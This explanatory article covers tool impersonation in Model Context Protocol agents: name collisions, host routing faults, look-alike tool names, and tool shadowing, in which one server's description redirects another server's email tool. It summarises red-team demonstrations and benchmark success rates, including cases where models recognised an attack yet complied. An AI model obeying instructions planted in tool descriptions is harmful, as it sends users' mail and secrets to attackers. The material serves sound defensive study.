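# Tool and agent impersonation when many servers share one model's context

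## How do many servers come to share one model's context?

Tool and agent impersonation is a failure in which an AI agent mistakes one tool, server or other agent for another. This can happen by accident, when two developers pick the same name, or by design, when a developer chooses a name or writes the accompanying text to cause the mix-up. Both kinds of mistake depend on how agents connect to outside software, and above all on the usual arrangement, in which the model reads descriptions by many unrelated authors as a single piece of text.

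A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email or look up a forecast on its own. A language-model agent is a model in a loop with ordinary software. The model writes a request for an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. The application that runs this loop is called the host. Examples include Claude Desktop and the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code. The actions the model can request are called tools, and many of them come from servers, which are programs that somebody other than the host's maker may have written and may be running.

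The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, gives hosts and servers a common language. When its developers released the current version on 28 July 2026, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anyone can write a server and list it in a public directory. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six such directories in the summer of 2025.

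### The host keeps its servers apart

For example, a user named Nora might connect her host to two unrelated servers. Her email company runs the first, which offers the tools `search_mail` and `send_email`. She found the second, which offers `get_forecast`, in a public directory and doesn't know its developer.

The host creates a separate client for each server, a component that connects only to that server. In the official Model Context Protocol (2026) guide's example, Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server for Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when it connects to a server for local files. A server can run on the user's own machine, where it exchanges messages with the host through its standard input and output, or on someone else's, where the messages travel over HTTP, like web traffic.

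The protocol's designers meant this separation as a security measure. One principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. The host keeps the full history and controls whatever passes between servers. So Nora's host sends the weather server a place and a day, but not her mail or the mail server's list of tools.

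### One request, step by step

Suppose Nora types: "Email Tom the forecast for Keswick on Saturday."

1. **The host collects the tools.** Each client sends its server a `tools/list` message, usually before the user has typed anything. The server answers with its tool definitions. The fields that matter most, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* sets them out, are a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does, and an input schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. The server's developer writes all of these. The list need not stay fixed, either: a server can change it later, and a host that has subscribed to change notices will fetch it again.

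2. **The host merges the lists.** The sample code in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* does this in a few lines: go through the clients, ask each for its tools, append the answers to one list, and register that list with the conversation. The code adds nothing to mark which server a tool came from. Nora's merged list would look roughly like this:

| Name | Description | Arguments |
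|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | Find messages in the user's mailbox | query |
| `send_email` | Send a message from the user's account | to, subject, body |
| `get_forecast` | Return the weather forecast for a place and day | place, day |

3. **The host sends everything to the model.** Li and Gao break the request into three parts: the system prompt, which holds the host maker's standing instructions; the merged tool list, together with any tools built into the host; and the conversation so far, ending with Nora's sentence.

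4. **The model answers with a tool name and arguments.** Here it would first return `get_forecast`, with "Keswick" and "Saturday". The model has executed nothing at this point. As OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains to developers, running the code is the application's job.

5. **The host routes the call.** It works out which server offers a tool of that name and sends a `tools/call` message through that server's client. In the sample code of an earlier Model Context Protocol guide, the function that finds the right connection takes the tool's name as its only input. The name is therefore doing the work of an address, although the protocol asks only that names be unique within a single server.

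6. **The result goes back to the model.** The forecast joins the conversation as more text. The model reads it and returns a second call, `send_email`, with Tom's address and a message. The host passes this call to the mail server, and the model tells Nora that the email has gone.

Nora may get a chance to step in. The protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and the four hosts that Li and Gao examined (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) ask for confirmation by default. But these hosts also offer an auto-run mode that skips confirmation, and some display settings hide a call's arguments and results, so a user may see that an email was sent but not where it went.

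### The model reads one text

The two servers stay separate at every step of that sequence except when the model chooses. At that step, the model reads text from Nora's email company together with text from an unknown weather developer, because Nora's host has placed them side by side.

When a developer supplies tools through Anthropic's API, the API builds one system prompt from them. According to Anthropic's *Define tools* documentation, this prompt contains formatting instructions, then the tool definitions, then the developer's own system prompt, then some tool settings. OpenAI's software also inserts the definitions into the system message, according to its documentation, in a syntax that OpenAI has trained its models to read. A sentence by the weather developer therefore ends up next to the host maker's standing instructions, in a part of the text that the host maker normally writes.

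Inside that text there are no clients or connections. Everything the model has read, including the description of `get_forecast`, can affect whether it calls `send_email` and what it puts in the "to" field. The weather server still cannot read the mail server's messages, so the protocol's promise holds in a narrow sense, but the weather server's developer can write text that affects how the model uses the mail server.

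Telling the model to disregard tool descriptions would not help much, because it has to follow the honest ones to use an unfamiliar tool at all. In its advice to developers, Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and asks that they cover when to use a tool and when not to. A good description is therefore partly an instruction, and nothing in the format distinguishes a legitimate instruction about a tool from an illegitimate one.

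According to the Model Context Protocol guide, MCP "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs or manage the provided context", so each host maker decides how to merge and label the tools. Cursor, for instance, puts the server's name in front of the tool's name so that its models can identify which server each tool belongs to. This label is useful, but it is also just text, and it shares one context with the tool descriptions from every server.

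Not all hosts load every tool definition at the start. With dozens of servers, the definitions can take up most of the text a model can read at once. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices*, loading everything takes about 150,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which models process text), while loading on demand takes about 2,000. In the on-demand design, the host gives the model a search tool and adds full definitions only for the tools the model picks. The guide suggests switching to this design once definitions take up 1 to 5 percent of the available space. Nora's three tools would probably never reach that point.

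Searching reduces the number of strangers' tool definitions in any one conversation, but it does not restore the separation between servers, because the search can cover every server's tools and the results land in the same text. The guide also describes having the model write a short program that calls several tools, which the host then runs in a closed environment. Data can then pass from one server to another without the model reading it. The guide warns that one server's results are still untrusted input to the next, and the model still has to read about the tools before it can write the program.

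### Agents that call other agents

An agent can also hand work to another agent through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) reports that version 1.0 followed in March 2026 and that the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation that August. The main difference from MCP is how much the caller can see. An MCP host receives each tool's name and inputs, while an A2A caller sends a task and watches its status without access to the other agent's tools, memory or plans. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* page recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, and a single system will often use both. The calling agent again relies on the other party's own description when it decides where to send a task. That description is a file called an Agent Card, written by the other agent's operator.

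### A few terms from security

Authentication means establishing who someone is, and authorization means deciding what they may do. Nora authenticates herself when she signs in to her email company, and she authorizes her host when she allows it to send mail but not delete any. Neither implies the other. Even if the weather developer proved beyond doubt who he is, that would not give him the right to influence her mail.

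A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. A host that stores the hash of a tool definition can therefore detect a later change of even one character, but it can't tell from the hash whether the original definition was deceptive.

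A public key is one half of a pair of numbers. Its owner keeps the other half, the private key, secret and shares the public half with anyone, so that others can check whether they are dealing with the holder of the private key. The public key doesn't include its owner's name, so anyone who wants to know whether a key belongs to Nora's email company has to find out from a source they already trust.

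A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message using that key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true.

### Four meanings of "identity"

Asking whether a server "is who it claims to be" combines several questions, because people use "identity" to mean the label a user or model sees, the network address the host connects to, the person or company in control, and the software that runs. All four usually refer to the same server, so it is easy to check one and believe you have checked the rest.

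| Meaning | For Nora's mail server | What can change behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The word "Mail" in her host | Everything, since any server can carry the same label |
| Network address | A web address at the email company's domain | The owner, if the company gives up the domain |
| Controlling party | The email company | The address and the software, whenever the company likes |
| Running software | The program that answers, in its current version | The operator, since someone else can run a copy |

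Li and Gao describe how a server's directory entry can stay the same while a new person takes control of what it links to. Most servers in the directories they studied are on GitHub, a code-sharing site where the developer's account name is part of the address. If a developer deletes the account, GitHub lets anyone register the name after 90 days. Whoever registers it can then control what the directory's unchanged link leads to.

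Each of the security tools above addresses only some of these meanings. A hash can identify the exact software or the exact wording of a definition. A signature can be traced to the holder of a key, and to a person or company if someone trustworthy has linked the key to them. Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the label is accurate.

The label is also the part that a server's developer controls most freely. It may come from the user's settings or a directory, but MCP also lets a server state its name and version in a field called `serverInfo`. Hosts have a matching field, `clientInfo`. Until the July 2026 version, the two sides exchanged these fields once, at the start of a connection. Now they normally include them with every request and result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview*, part of the 2026-07-28 specification, each sender supplies its own information and the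 protocol does not verify it. The fields are for display, logging and debugging, and the *Overview* advises developers against relying on them for security decisions. The protocol would not stop the weather developer from entering the email company's name in his server's field.

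## What happens when two tools have the same name?

Suppose the weather developer updates his server to email storm warnings and names the new tool `send_email`. Nora's host now has two tools with that name. One sends messages from her own account through her email company, while the other sends them from the weather service's address, so the text passes through the weather developer's server first. When the model calls `send_email`, the host has to choose which server to send the call to.

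Two tools with the same name create a name collision, which can happen by accident. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP, notes that earlier studies used "name collision" and "shadowing attack" inconsistently for similar ideas. The terms are worth keeping distinct because a collision comes from the names alone, while in shadowing, one server's description changes how the model uses another server's tool, even if the two names are completely different.

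### The rule in the specification

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification of 28 July 2026, a tool's name should be unique within its server, but no rule requires it to be unique across servers. According to a note on the MCP tools page, hosts and proxies (programs that pass messages between hosts and servers) may therefore end up with two tools named `search` when they merge lists. They should have a way to distinguish them, such as prefixing each name with a server identifier. They should not rely on the name in `serverInfo`, because two servers can supply the same one. If Nora's host built its prefixes from that field, two servers that both reported the name "mail" would get the same prefix.

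In specifications, "should" marks strong advice that a developer can depart from for a good reason, while "must" marks a requirement. A host that ignores this advice and sends every `send_email` call to whichever server comes first isn't breaking a rule.

Advice on name collisions is recent. SEP-986, an earlier proposal to standardize tool names in the Model Context Protocol, mostly covers format. It limits names to 1 to 64 characters, bars spaces, and allows a forward slash so that developers can write names like `user-profile/update`. It calls for names to be unique "within their namespace" but doesn't define a namespace, and it lists "None" under "Security Implications". That is fair for a rule about which characters to allow, but the proposal doesn't address what happens when two servers follow the rule and pick the same name.

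The November 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol adopted the guidance but raised the limit to 128 characters, dropped the slash and recommended unique names within a server. It gave no advice on merging tool lists. The July 2026 revision does, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of differences between the two revisions, doesn't mention the new advice, so a developer who updated a host from that list alone would have missed it.

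### Four ways to settle a collision

Suppose Nora's settings list the mail server before the weather server, and the model wants to send Tom his forecast. The outcome depends on the rule her host follows.

| Rule | Where the call goes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First listed wins | The mail server | Nobody can reach the weather tool, and swapping the two servers in the settings sends Nora's mail to the weather developer |
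| Last registered wins | The weather server | A newly connected server takes over an existing tool without any warning |
| Prefix | Whichever of `mail_send_email` and `weather_send_email` the model names | The model can name the wrong one |
| Reject | Nowhere; the host reports an error | Nora can't use the tools until someone renames or removes one |

A developer can end up with "last registered wins" by accident. If a program stores tools in a table keyed by name, the second `send_email` overwrites the first. There is little evidence of this happening in practice. PulseAugur's *Claude agent developer finds silent tool name collisions in MCP spec* is a machine-written summary of one developer's account, in which three tool names (`search`, `create_issue` and `list_files`) collided and the agent filed issues in the wrong place. The developer fixed it by adding server identifiers to the names.

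Prefixes are a common remedy, but not every system adds them automatically. The coding agent Claude Code does. Agno, a framework for building agents, introduced them in November 2025 as a setting that developers have to turn on (Agno, *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments*, 2025).

The company Stacklok makes a gateway that combines many servers into one and supports several of these rules. Stacklok's *Tool aggregation and conflict resolution* gives the example of GitHub and Jira, two services that programmers use to track work, which both offer a tool called `create_issue`. By default, the gateway renames these tools `github_create_issue` and `jira_create_issue`, using the identifier that the person running the gateway gave each server. That person can instead deliberately apply "first listed wins" by ranking the servers, and the gateway then keeps the higher-ranked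 server's tool and hides the other from the model. They can also choose to rename the tools by hand, in which case the gateway won't start while any collision remains.

The ranking rule doesn't apply if one of the colliding tools comes from a server outside the ranking. In that case, the gateway drops every tool with that name, including the ranked server's, and logs an error. Stacklok explains that someone may already have written an access rule for `create_issue`, and that choosing one of the tools could silently apply the rule to a different server's tool. Nora could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If she has allowed her host to run `send_email` without asking her, and the host stores that permission under the bare name, the permission also covers the weather developer's tool.

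Rejecting duplicate tool names prevents unnoticed mix-ups. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, raises an error when two servers share a tool name, and Pydantic AI, a similar toolkit, also rejects duplicates. However, any connected server can then stop the agent by adding one tool whose name is already taken, perhaps months after Nora approved the server. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, has faced a similar choice when new domains clashed with names already in private use.

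### When the host overrules the model

A post on Cursor's user forum, *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, describes an accidental collision. The user had connected a server for GitHub and another for the note-taking program Obsidian, and both offered a tool named `get_file_contents`. A call meant for Obsidian went to GitHub's tool, which returned an error because the call lacked `owner`, an argument that only GitHub's version requires. The user's only workaround was to give up one of the servers. A collision can also happen with just one server. Another user in the thread had seen a clash between a server's `edit_file` and Cursor's built-in tool of the same name.

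In this case the mistake was obvious because the two tools took different arguments. Such differences may be fairly typical. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), which draws on records of 367,174 tools from five directories, reports that tools with the same name and a similar description often differ in their arguments. But when the arguments match, the wrong server can accept the call without a visible error.

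Li and Gao tested for this silent version. They ran their own servers on the four hosts in their study. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with every host except Claude Desktop, which supported only Claude Sonnet 4. Two of the servers offered `send_email`, and each returned a success message that identified the server. They then used OpenAI's logs to compare the tool the model chose with the tool the host ran.

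In the run Li and Gao document, Cursor gave the model both tools with the server names in front, and the user asked for a one-word email. The model chose the second server's tool, but the success message came from the first server. Whichever tool the model chose, Cursor ran the one that appeared earlier in its list, which followed the order of the servers in the user's configuration file. Li and Gao found this fault only in Cursor. They ran each pairing of host and model five times, which is enough to show that the fault exists but, as they acknowledge, not to estimate how often attacks would succeed.

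The model used the prefix correctly. For a prefix to work, the host has to look up the full name to find the right server, and only then remove the prefix and send that server the tool's original name. Cursor's behavior is consistent with removing the prefix first and then searching for the original name. Nothing in the conversation would normally show the error, since the result is added as the answer to the model's call. It was visible here only because the test servers identified themselves in their replies.

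Li and Gao reported the fault to Cursor, which acknowledged it and classed it as a functional issue. That is partly reasonable, because a hostile server gains nothing from this rule unless it is listed above its target in the user's file. But I would call the fault a security problem as well, even if an accidental name clash is the more likely cause. The user's message went to a server that the model had not chosen, and if the servers were listed in the reverse order, the same fault could send private mail to a stranger.

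Descriptions can add to the confusion when they refer to other tools by name. In the directory listings they examined, Li and Gao found five servers whose descriptions included instructions to use another tool, apparently because their developers hadn't realized that a second server might offer a tool with the same name. One email server's description, for example, has an instruction to call a second tool after listing messages. A host that adds prefixes to tool names may not update the names inside the descriptions.

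### Calls to tools that are gone

The same experiments also revealed a related fault: the model sometimes requests a tool that no longer exists. When a user removes a server, its tools disappear from the host's list, but earlier messages in the conversation still mention them. If the user reopens that conversation and makes a similar request, the model may find no suitable tool in the current list and request the old one from the history instead.

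None of the four hosts checked whether the requested tool was still on the list before trying to run it, and the call failed. Windsurf handled this best and Cline worst. A failed call can do harm because the host passes the error message back to the model, which may then choose an unsuitable tool from another server.

A host could catch these calls with a simple check, which Iyer (2026) calls "intentionally trivial" in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*. Before running a call, the host rejects it if the tool isn't in its current list. It then checks the arguments against the tool's schema and rejects the call if any are undeclared, missing or of the wrong type. When several servers share a context, the host looks up the tool by both server and name, so a name that matches tools on two servers is not enough.

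Iyer tried this on ten models. With several servers merged into one list, the models produced 154 faulty calls, including invented tools and name collisions, and the check rejected all of them. This perfect score is limited evidence that the check works well. In the paper's single-list tests, as Iyer acknowledges, the check and the labels that mark a call as faulty rely on the same list, so much of their agreement follows from how they are defined.

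Those single-list tests do show that the way a host presents its tools matters. Given prompts written to provoke mistakes, the ten models asked for nonexistent tools 34 times when the prompt only described the tools in text, and 3 times when the model provider's API constrained the output to the available tools. Two small models made all 3 of those requests.

### How common are accidental collisions?

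Microsoft's 2025 survey, *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, has the best count. The researchers sampled servers from Smithery, a directory with more than 7,000 entries, and added popular ones from Docker's directory. They started each server and retrieved its list of tools. After they removed duplicates and servers that were empty or wouldn't start, 1,470 remained.

One study found name collisions among 775 tools, about 6 percent of the 12,643 whose arguments it analyzed. The most common shared name was `search`, on 32 servers, followed by `get_user` and `execute_query` with 11 each and `list_tables` with 10. `update_task`, `generate_image` and `send_message` had 9 each, and `execute_command`, `list_tasks` and `search_files` had 8. Some of these tools only look things up, but a misdirected call to `send_message` or `execute_command` could do damage that the user can't undo.

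These figures describe a whole catalogue, and nobody connects every server in it. If Nora picked ten of the 1,470 servers at random, the chance that at least two offered `search` would be only about 2 percent. Collisions are probably more frequent in real setups than in random picks, because people choose servers to suit their work. Someone who works with two databases, for example, will probably connect two database servers, which are the most likely to share `execute_query` and `list_tables`. The survey did not measure how often collisions occur in real setups.

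Microsoft's researchers recommended that MCP adopt formal namespaces, which would add the server's name to every tool's name. The July 2026 specification leaves namespacing to hosts and proxies.

The survey also found names that differ only slightly. For web search alone, it lists `websearch`, `web_search`, `search_web`, `search-web`, `google_search` and more than a dozen others. A computer treats these as different names, so none of the four rules in the table would apply. A model choosing a web search tool could reasonably pick any of them.

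### Look-alike names on purpose

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested whether an attacker could exploit this. Their benchmark covers twelve kinds of attack on agents that use MCP, and it runs real tools instead of simulating them. For the name-collision attack, they copied a legitimate tool's description, gave the copy nearly the same name with a short suffix such as a version number, and offered the model both tools. Because the names differed, the host could route the call correctly, so the result depended on which tool the model chose.

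Picking the wrong tool does no harm by itself in this setup, so the researchers combined the look-alike with a second attack. When called, the fake tool returned a false error message with instructions to do something harmful, such as copying a phone number out of a private file. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the harmful action took place, which required the model to pick the fake tool and then follow the instructions in the error message.

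The attack's success rate averaged 14.62 percent across ten models, the lowest of the twelve attacks. It never succeeded against GPT-5, but it succeeded in 35 percent of runs against Qwen3 8B and in 6.25 to 17.5 percent against the other eight models.

The benchmark also has a test of the false error alone, in which the honest tool is absent. Dividing the combined rate by the rate from that test gives a crude estimate of how often a model picked the look-alike:

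| Model | False error alone | Look-alike name plus false error | Implied share picking the look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.25% | 13.75% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 65.90% | 15.00% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.92% | 15.00% | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.55% | 35.00% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.05% | 17.50% | 103% |
| GPT-5 | 1.31% | 0.00% | no useful estimate |

The impossible figure for Llama 3.1 70B shows that the exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight. The estimate assumes that a model obeys a false error equally often in both tests, and the two tests may not use the same mix of tasks. The estimate still suggests that several models picked the look-alike more often than the headline rate implies. GPT-5's rate of zero is weak evidence about how it handles names, because it almost always ignored the false error and so could have picked the fake tool many times without the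 attack counting as a success.

All ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose differently. The benchmark also did not test tools with identical names, where the host's rule for duplicate names would matter too.

### Why a prefix doesn't settle the choice

With a working prefix, `mail_send_email` always reaches the mail server and `weather_send_email` always reaches the weather server. This fixes the fault in Cursor, but the model still has to work out which tool Nora wants, because she asked it to email Tom without mentioning a server.

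A stricter check on the call wouldn't help either. Both tools take a recipient, a subject and a body, so a call to either one is valid. More generally, Iyer states that if the arguments fit the schema of the tool the model named, no check against the list of tools can show that a different tool was intended. The right call depends on the user's intention, which the list doesn't record.

A prefix can help the model choose between the tools if the prefix is accurate. A label from the user's own settings is safer than one from `serverInfo`, but people often set up a server by pasting an example from its developer's page, label included. A developer willing to squat on a package name that resembles a well-known one could just as easily suggest a familiar label. Every call made with that prefix would then go to the wrong company.

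Otherwise the model has to rely on the tools' descriptions. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) argues that when several servers offer tools that do the same job, the quality of the description mainly determines which one the model picks. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In another of their tests, the rival tool had a boastful sentence in its description instead of a look-alike suffix, and the same false error succeeded in 30.38 percent of runs, about twice as often as with the suffix.

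## How can one server's tool change the use of another's?

A tool's description can persuade the model to pick that tool over a rival, and it can also change how the model uses a tool from a different server. Suppose the weather developer has withdrawn his `send_email`, so that every tool on Nora's host has its own name, and has rewritten the description of `get_forecast`. The new text still explains how to ask for a forecast, but it adds a false rule about outgoing mail. Nora types, "Tell Tom I'll be late." The model correctly picks her email company's `send_email` and never calls `get_forecast`. But it has read every tool's description, including the false rule, so it puts the weather developer's address in the "to" field.

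In tool shadowing, one server's tool changes how the model uses another server's tool. It is a kind of tool poisoning, which means placing instructions to the model in a tool's definition or output. A simple poisoning attack gets data out through the malicious tool's own arguments, so the model has to call that tool. Shadowing can work without that call because the trusted tool sends the data.

### Invariant Labs' demonstration

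The security company Invariant Labs made both attacks public on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments on the code editor Cursor. In one, the description of a tool for adding numbers led the agent to read private files and pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument.

In the other experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a hostile server with another adding tool, whose description contained false instructions about the mail tool. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, it sent the email to the attacker instead. The agent didn't mention the change, which was visible only in the arguments of the call. The experiment shows that the attack was possible on one host in spring 2025, but Invariant Labs didn't report how often it worked.

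*Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) describes a second demonstration, which followed within days. Invariant Labs connected an agent to a WhatsApp server and to a hostile server offering a fact of the day. The hostile server changed its description after the user had accepted it, and the agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker through the user's own WhatsApp account. Cursor showed a confirmation box, but the stolen text was outside the visible part of the box, and Cursor hid the scroll bar.

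Another security company, Trail of Bits, showed that a tool's description can steer a model before anyone invokes the tool, and it called this "line jumping", according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

### Every check passes

The previous section's remedies, such as prefixes and unique names, don't help here. Nor does proving that the mail server is genuine. In Nora's case, the checks would come out like this:

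| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the tool's name unique? | Yes, only one server offers `send_email` |
| Did the host call the tool the model chose? | Yes |
| Is the mail server genuine? | Yes, her email company runs it |
| Does the request come from Nora's account? | Yes, her host has signed in |
| May her host send mail? | Yes, she allowed it |
| Do the arguments fit the schema? | Yes, the address is well formed |
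| Is this the person Nora wanted to write to? | No |

The email company receives a properly authenticated request to send a message but never sees what Nora typed. Her host has that text but relies on the model to interpret it, and the model is the only component the weather developer has misled. The email company's records will show that Nora wrote to the weather developer, which is technically true because the request was authenticated as hers.

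### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The term comes from a 1988 essay by Norm Hardy, a designer of operating systems. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

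The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to keep the two apart. Nora's agent is in a similar position. It has her authority to send mail, and it takes guidance from everyone whose text is in the shared context. The weather developer has no access to her mail account, but he only needs to influence the agent, which does.

Hardy also asks when the compiler became faulty. Its code for writing debugging output was originally correct and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler permission over the directory. Likewise, nothing is wrong with Nora's email software, but her use of it became unsafe when she connected a weather server. Neither the email company nor the weather company could have found this problem by inspecting its own product.

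Tymshare's first repair let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using for each file. This would be hard to do with a language model, because it would require tracing a particular address back to the sentence in the model's context that led to it. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a thing and authorizes its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for one output file instead of a file name, so the compiler could not apply its own permission to a file the user chose.

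For Nora, the equivalent would be permission to send one message to Tom, instead of permission to send mail to any address the model writes. The weather developer could still get the model to address a message to him, but the model would not have permission to send it. The difficulty is that something has to turn "Tell Tom" into that permission before the model reads the weather server's text.

In shadowing, the "confused deputy" is the agent. The Agentic AI Foundation uses the term for a related problem, in which a server acts with its own credentials for many callers and might give one caller access to another's data.

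### Tests on four hosts

Li and Gao repeated the mail attack on Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, with the same three models and five runs per pairing as in their test of duplicate names. They used a malicious tool's description on one server to try to replace the recipient in another server's `send_email`, and the malicious tool itself never ran. On Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, the attack succeeded in most settings and failed in one, GPT-4o in Windsurf.

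Claude Desktop was the only host that resisted at all on its own. It sometimes blocked the call and displayed a message that the request appeared to violate its usage policy. In other runs it displayed the same message but still sent the email, even though a user who saw the message would naturally assume the email had not been sent.

The other hosts ran the tool with whatever arguments the model returned. By default, every host but Cline also collapsed the arguments and results into a short summary, which hid the false address.

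In a related test, Li and Gao tried to use descriptions to make the model run additional tools belonging to other servers. Success ranged from 0 of 5 runs with GPT-4o in Cline to 5 of 5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in two hosts. In the reasoning that the hosts displayed, Gemini sometimes recognized the instructions as abnormal and decided to follow them anyway. The three models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and each result rests on only five runs.

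### A test across twelve frameworks

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurement. It examines whether frameworks for building agents protect the model from hostile tool descriptions or whether all the resistance comes from the model itself. The study covers 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, which gives 9,720 combinations. One of the 12 "frameworks" is a baseline that uses OpenAI's API directly.

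Each run connected the agent to a legitimate server with five working tools, three for files and two for web requests, and to a malicious server whose tools contained poisoned text. The researchers planted a secret in a folder the agent could read and gave the agent a harmless task. A third process stood in for the attacker's website and logged whatever it received. They ran all the tests on 22–24 July 2026.

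The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9 percent. The other runs ended in errors or used a model that the framework didn't support. "Succeeded" covers three strengths of evidence:

| Strongest evidence found | Runs | Share of successes | Share of all judged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a tool call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
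| A request reached the attacker's site, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The secret reached the attacker's site | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

In 1,067 of the runs in the top row, the agent put the attacker's web address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. These tools only recorded the call and never contacted the website, so the test could not have produced stronger evidence of a leak. A real attacker would have received whatever the arguments contained. In another 290 runs, the agent only read the planted file, which is a step toward a leak but not a leak itself. The overall rate is therefore between 2.8 and 22.9 percent, depending on what counts as harm.

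The researchers ran the whole set twice and got the same verdict for 93.5 percent of the combinations. They also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

#### Results by model

The choice of model made the largest difference:

| Model | Successful attacks | Judged runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
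| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 was about twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible explanation is the effort each company puts into alignment, though they didn't test it.

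A model can also have a low rate because it rarely manages to use tools at all. The study did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so it cannot rule this out. This could matter for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, two older models whose low rates did not vary across nine of the frameworks. It is a less likely explanation for Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description.

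A model can recognize an attack and still comply with it. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as an attack and then made the harmful call, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro had done a year earlier.

#### Results by framework

Nine of the twelve frameworks had success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent. One of the nine was the bare OpenAI API, at 25.3 percent, so the other eight had about the same success rate as using no framework. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found that none inspected tool descriptions before passing them to the model.

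The averages hide some variation. For a given model, the gap between the best and worst of these nine frameworks was typically about 10 percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick it was 36.5. The choice of framework could therefore matter to a developer who has already chosen a model, although the differences don't come from deliberate defenses against the attack.

Three frameworks fell outside the group:

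- **AG2 (4.6 percent)** rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. The model still asked for them, so the researchers warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice.
- **smolagents (34.4 percent)** presents tools to the model as program code, which seems to make hostile descriptions more effective.
- **Pydantic AI (16.6 percent)** refuses duplicate names. Fourteen of the 45 scenarios reused the name of a legitimate tool, so 250 runs ended before the model had read anything, and the study counted them as resisted.

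Without those 250 runs, Pydantic AI's rate is 123 out of 492, or 25 percent, the same as the others'. Refusing duplicate names stopped the attacks that relied on a name collision and had no visible effect on the rest. It would not help Nora, whose weather server reuses no names.

The handling of duplicate tool names also complicates the comparison. For LangChain, Google ADK, DSPy, smolagents and LlamaIndex, the researchers' own test code merged the two servers' tools and kept the malicious definition whenever two names matched. They did this because the frameworks' connecting code would otherwise fail or drop one definition. So in up to 14 scenarios, the malicious definition replaced the legitimate one because of the test setup. Four of these five frameworks belong to the group of nine, so some of the agreement within that group may come from the test code.

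#### The figure for shadowing

In the study's "semantic shadowing" category, the attack succeeded in 29 of 208 judged runs (13.9 percent). This rate deserves little weight because it comes from one scenario. Rates in other single-scenario categories ranged from 0 to 51.9 percent, so a differently worded shadowing attack could have given a very different result. The attack succeeded in 8 of 17 runs (47.1 percent) on the smolagents framework, and excluding those runs lowers the category's rate to 11 percent.

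The category is also narrower than shadowing as defined above. In the study's most successful scenarios, the malicious description names a legitimate tool and tells the model to send data with it, so one server's text again changes how the model uses another's tool. Most attacks in the "tool poisoning" category are delivered through descriptions, and attacks in that category succeeded in 27.2 percent of runs. The published categories don't separate the cases that used another server's tools, but the true rate for shadowing is probably higher than 13.9 percent.

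All 45 scenarios were single exchanges based on published techniques. Real attackers can adapt their wording to a particular model, which would raise the rates. Models may also have been trained on similar attacks, in which case a low score partly reflects that training.

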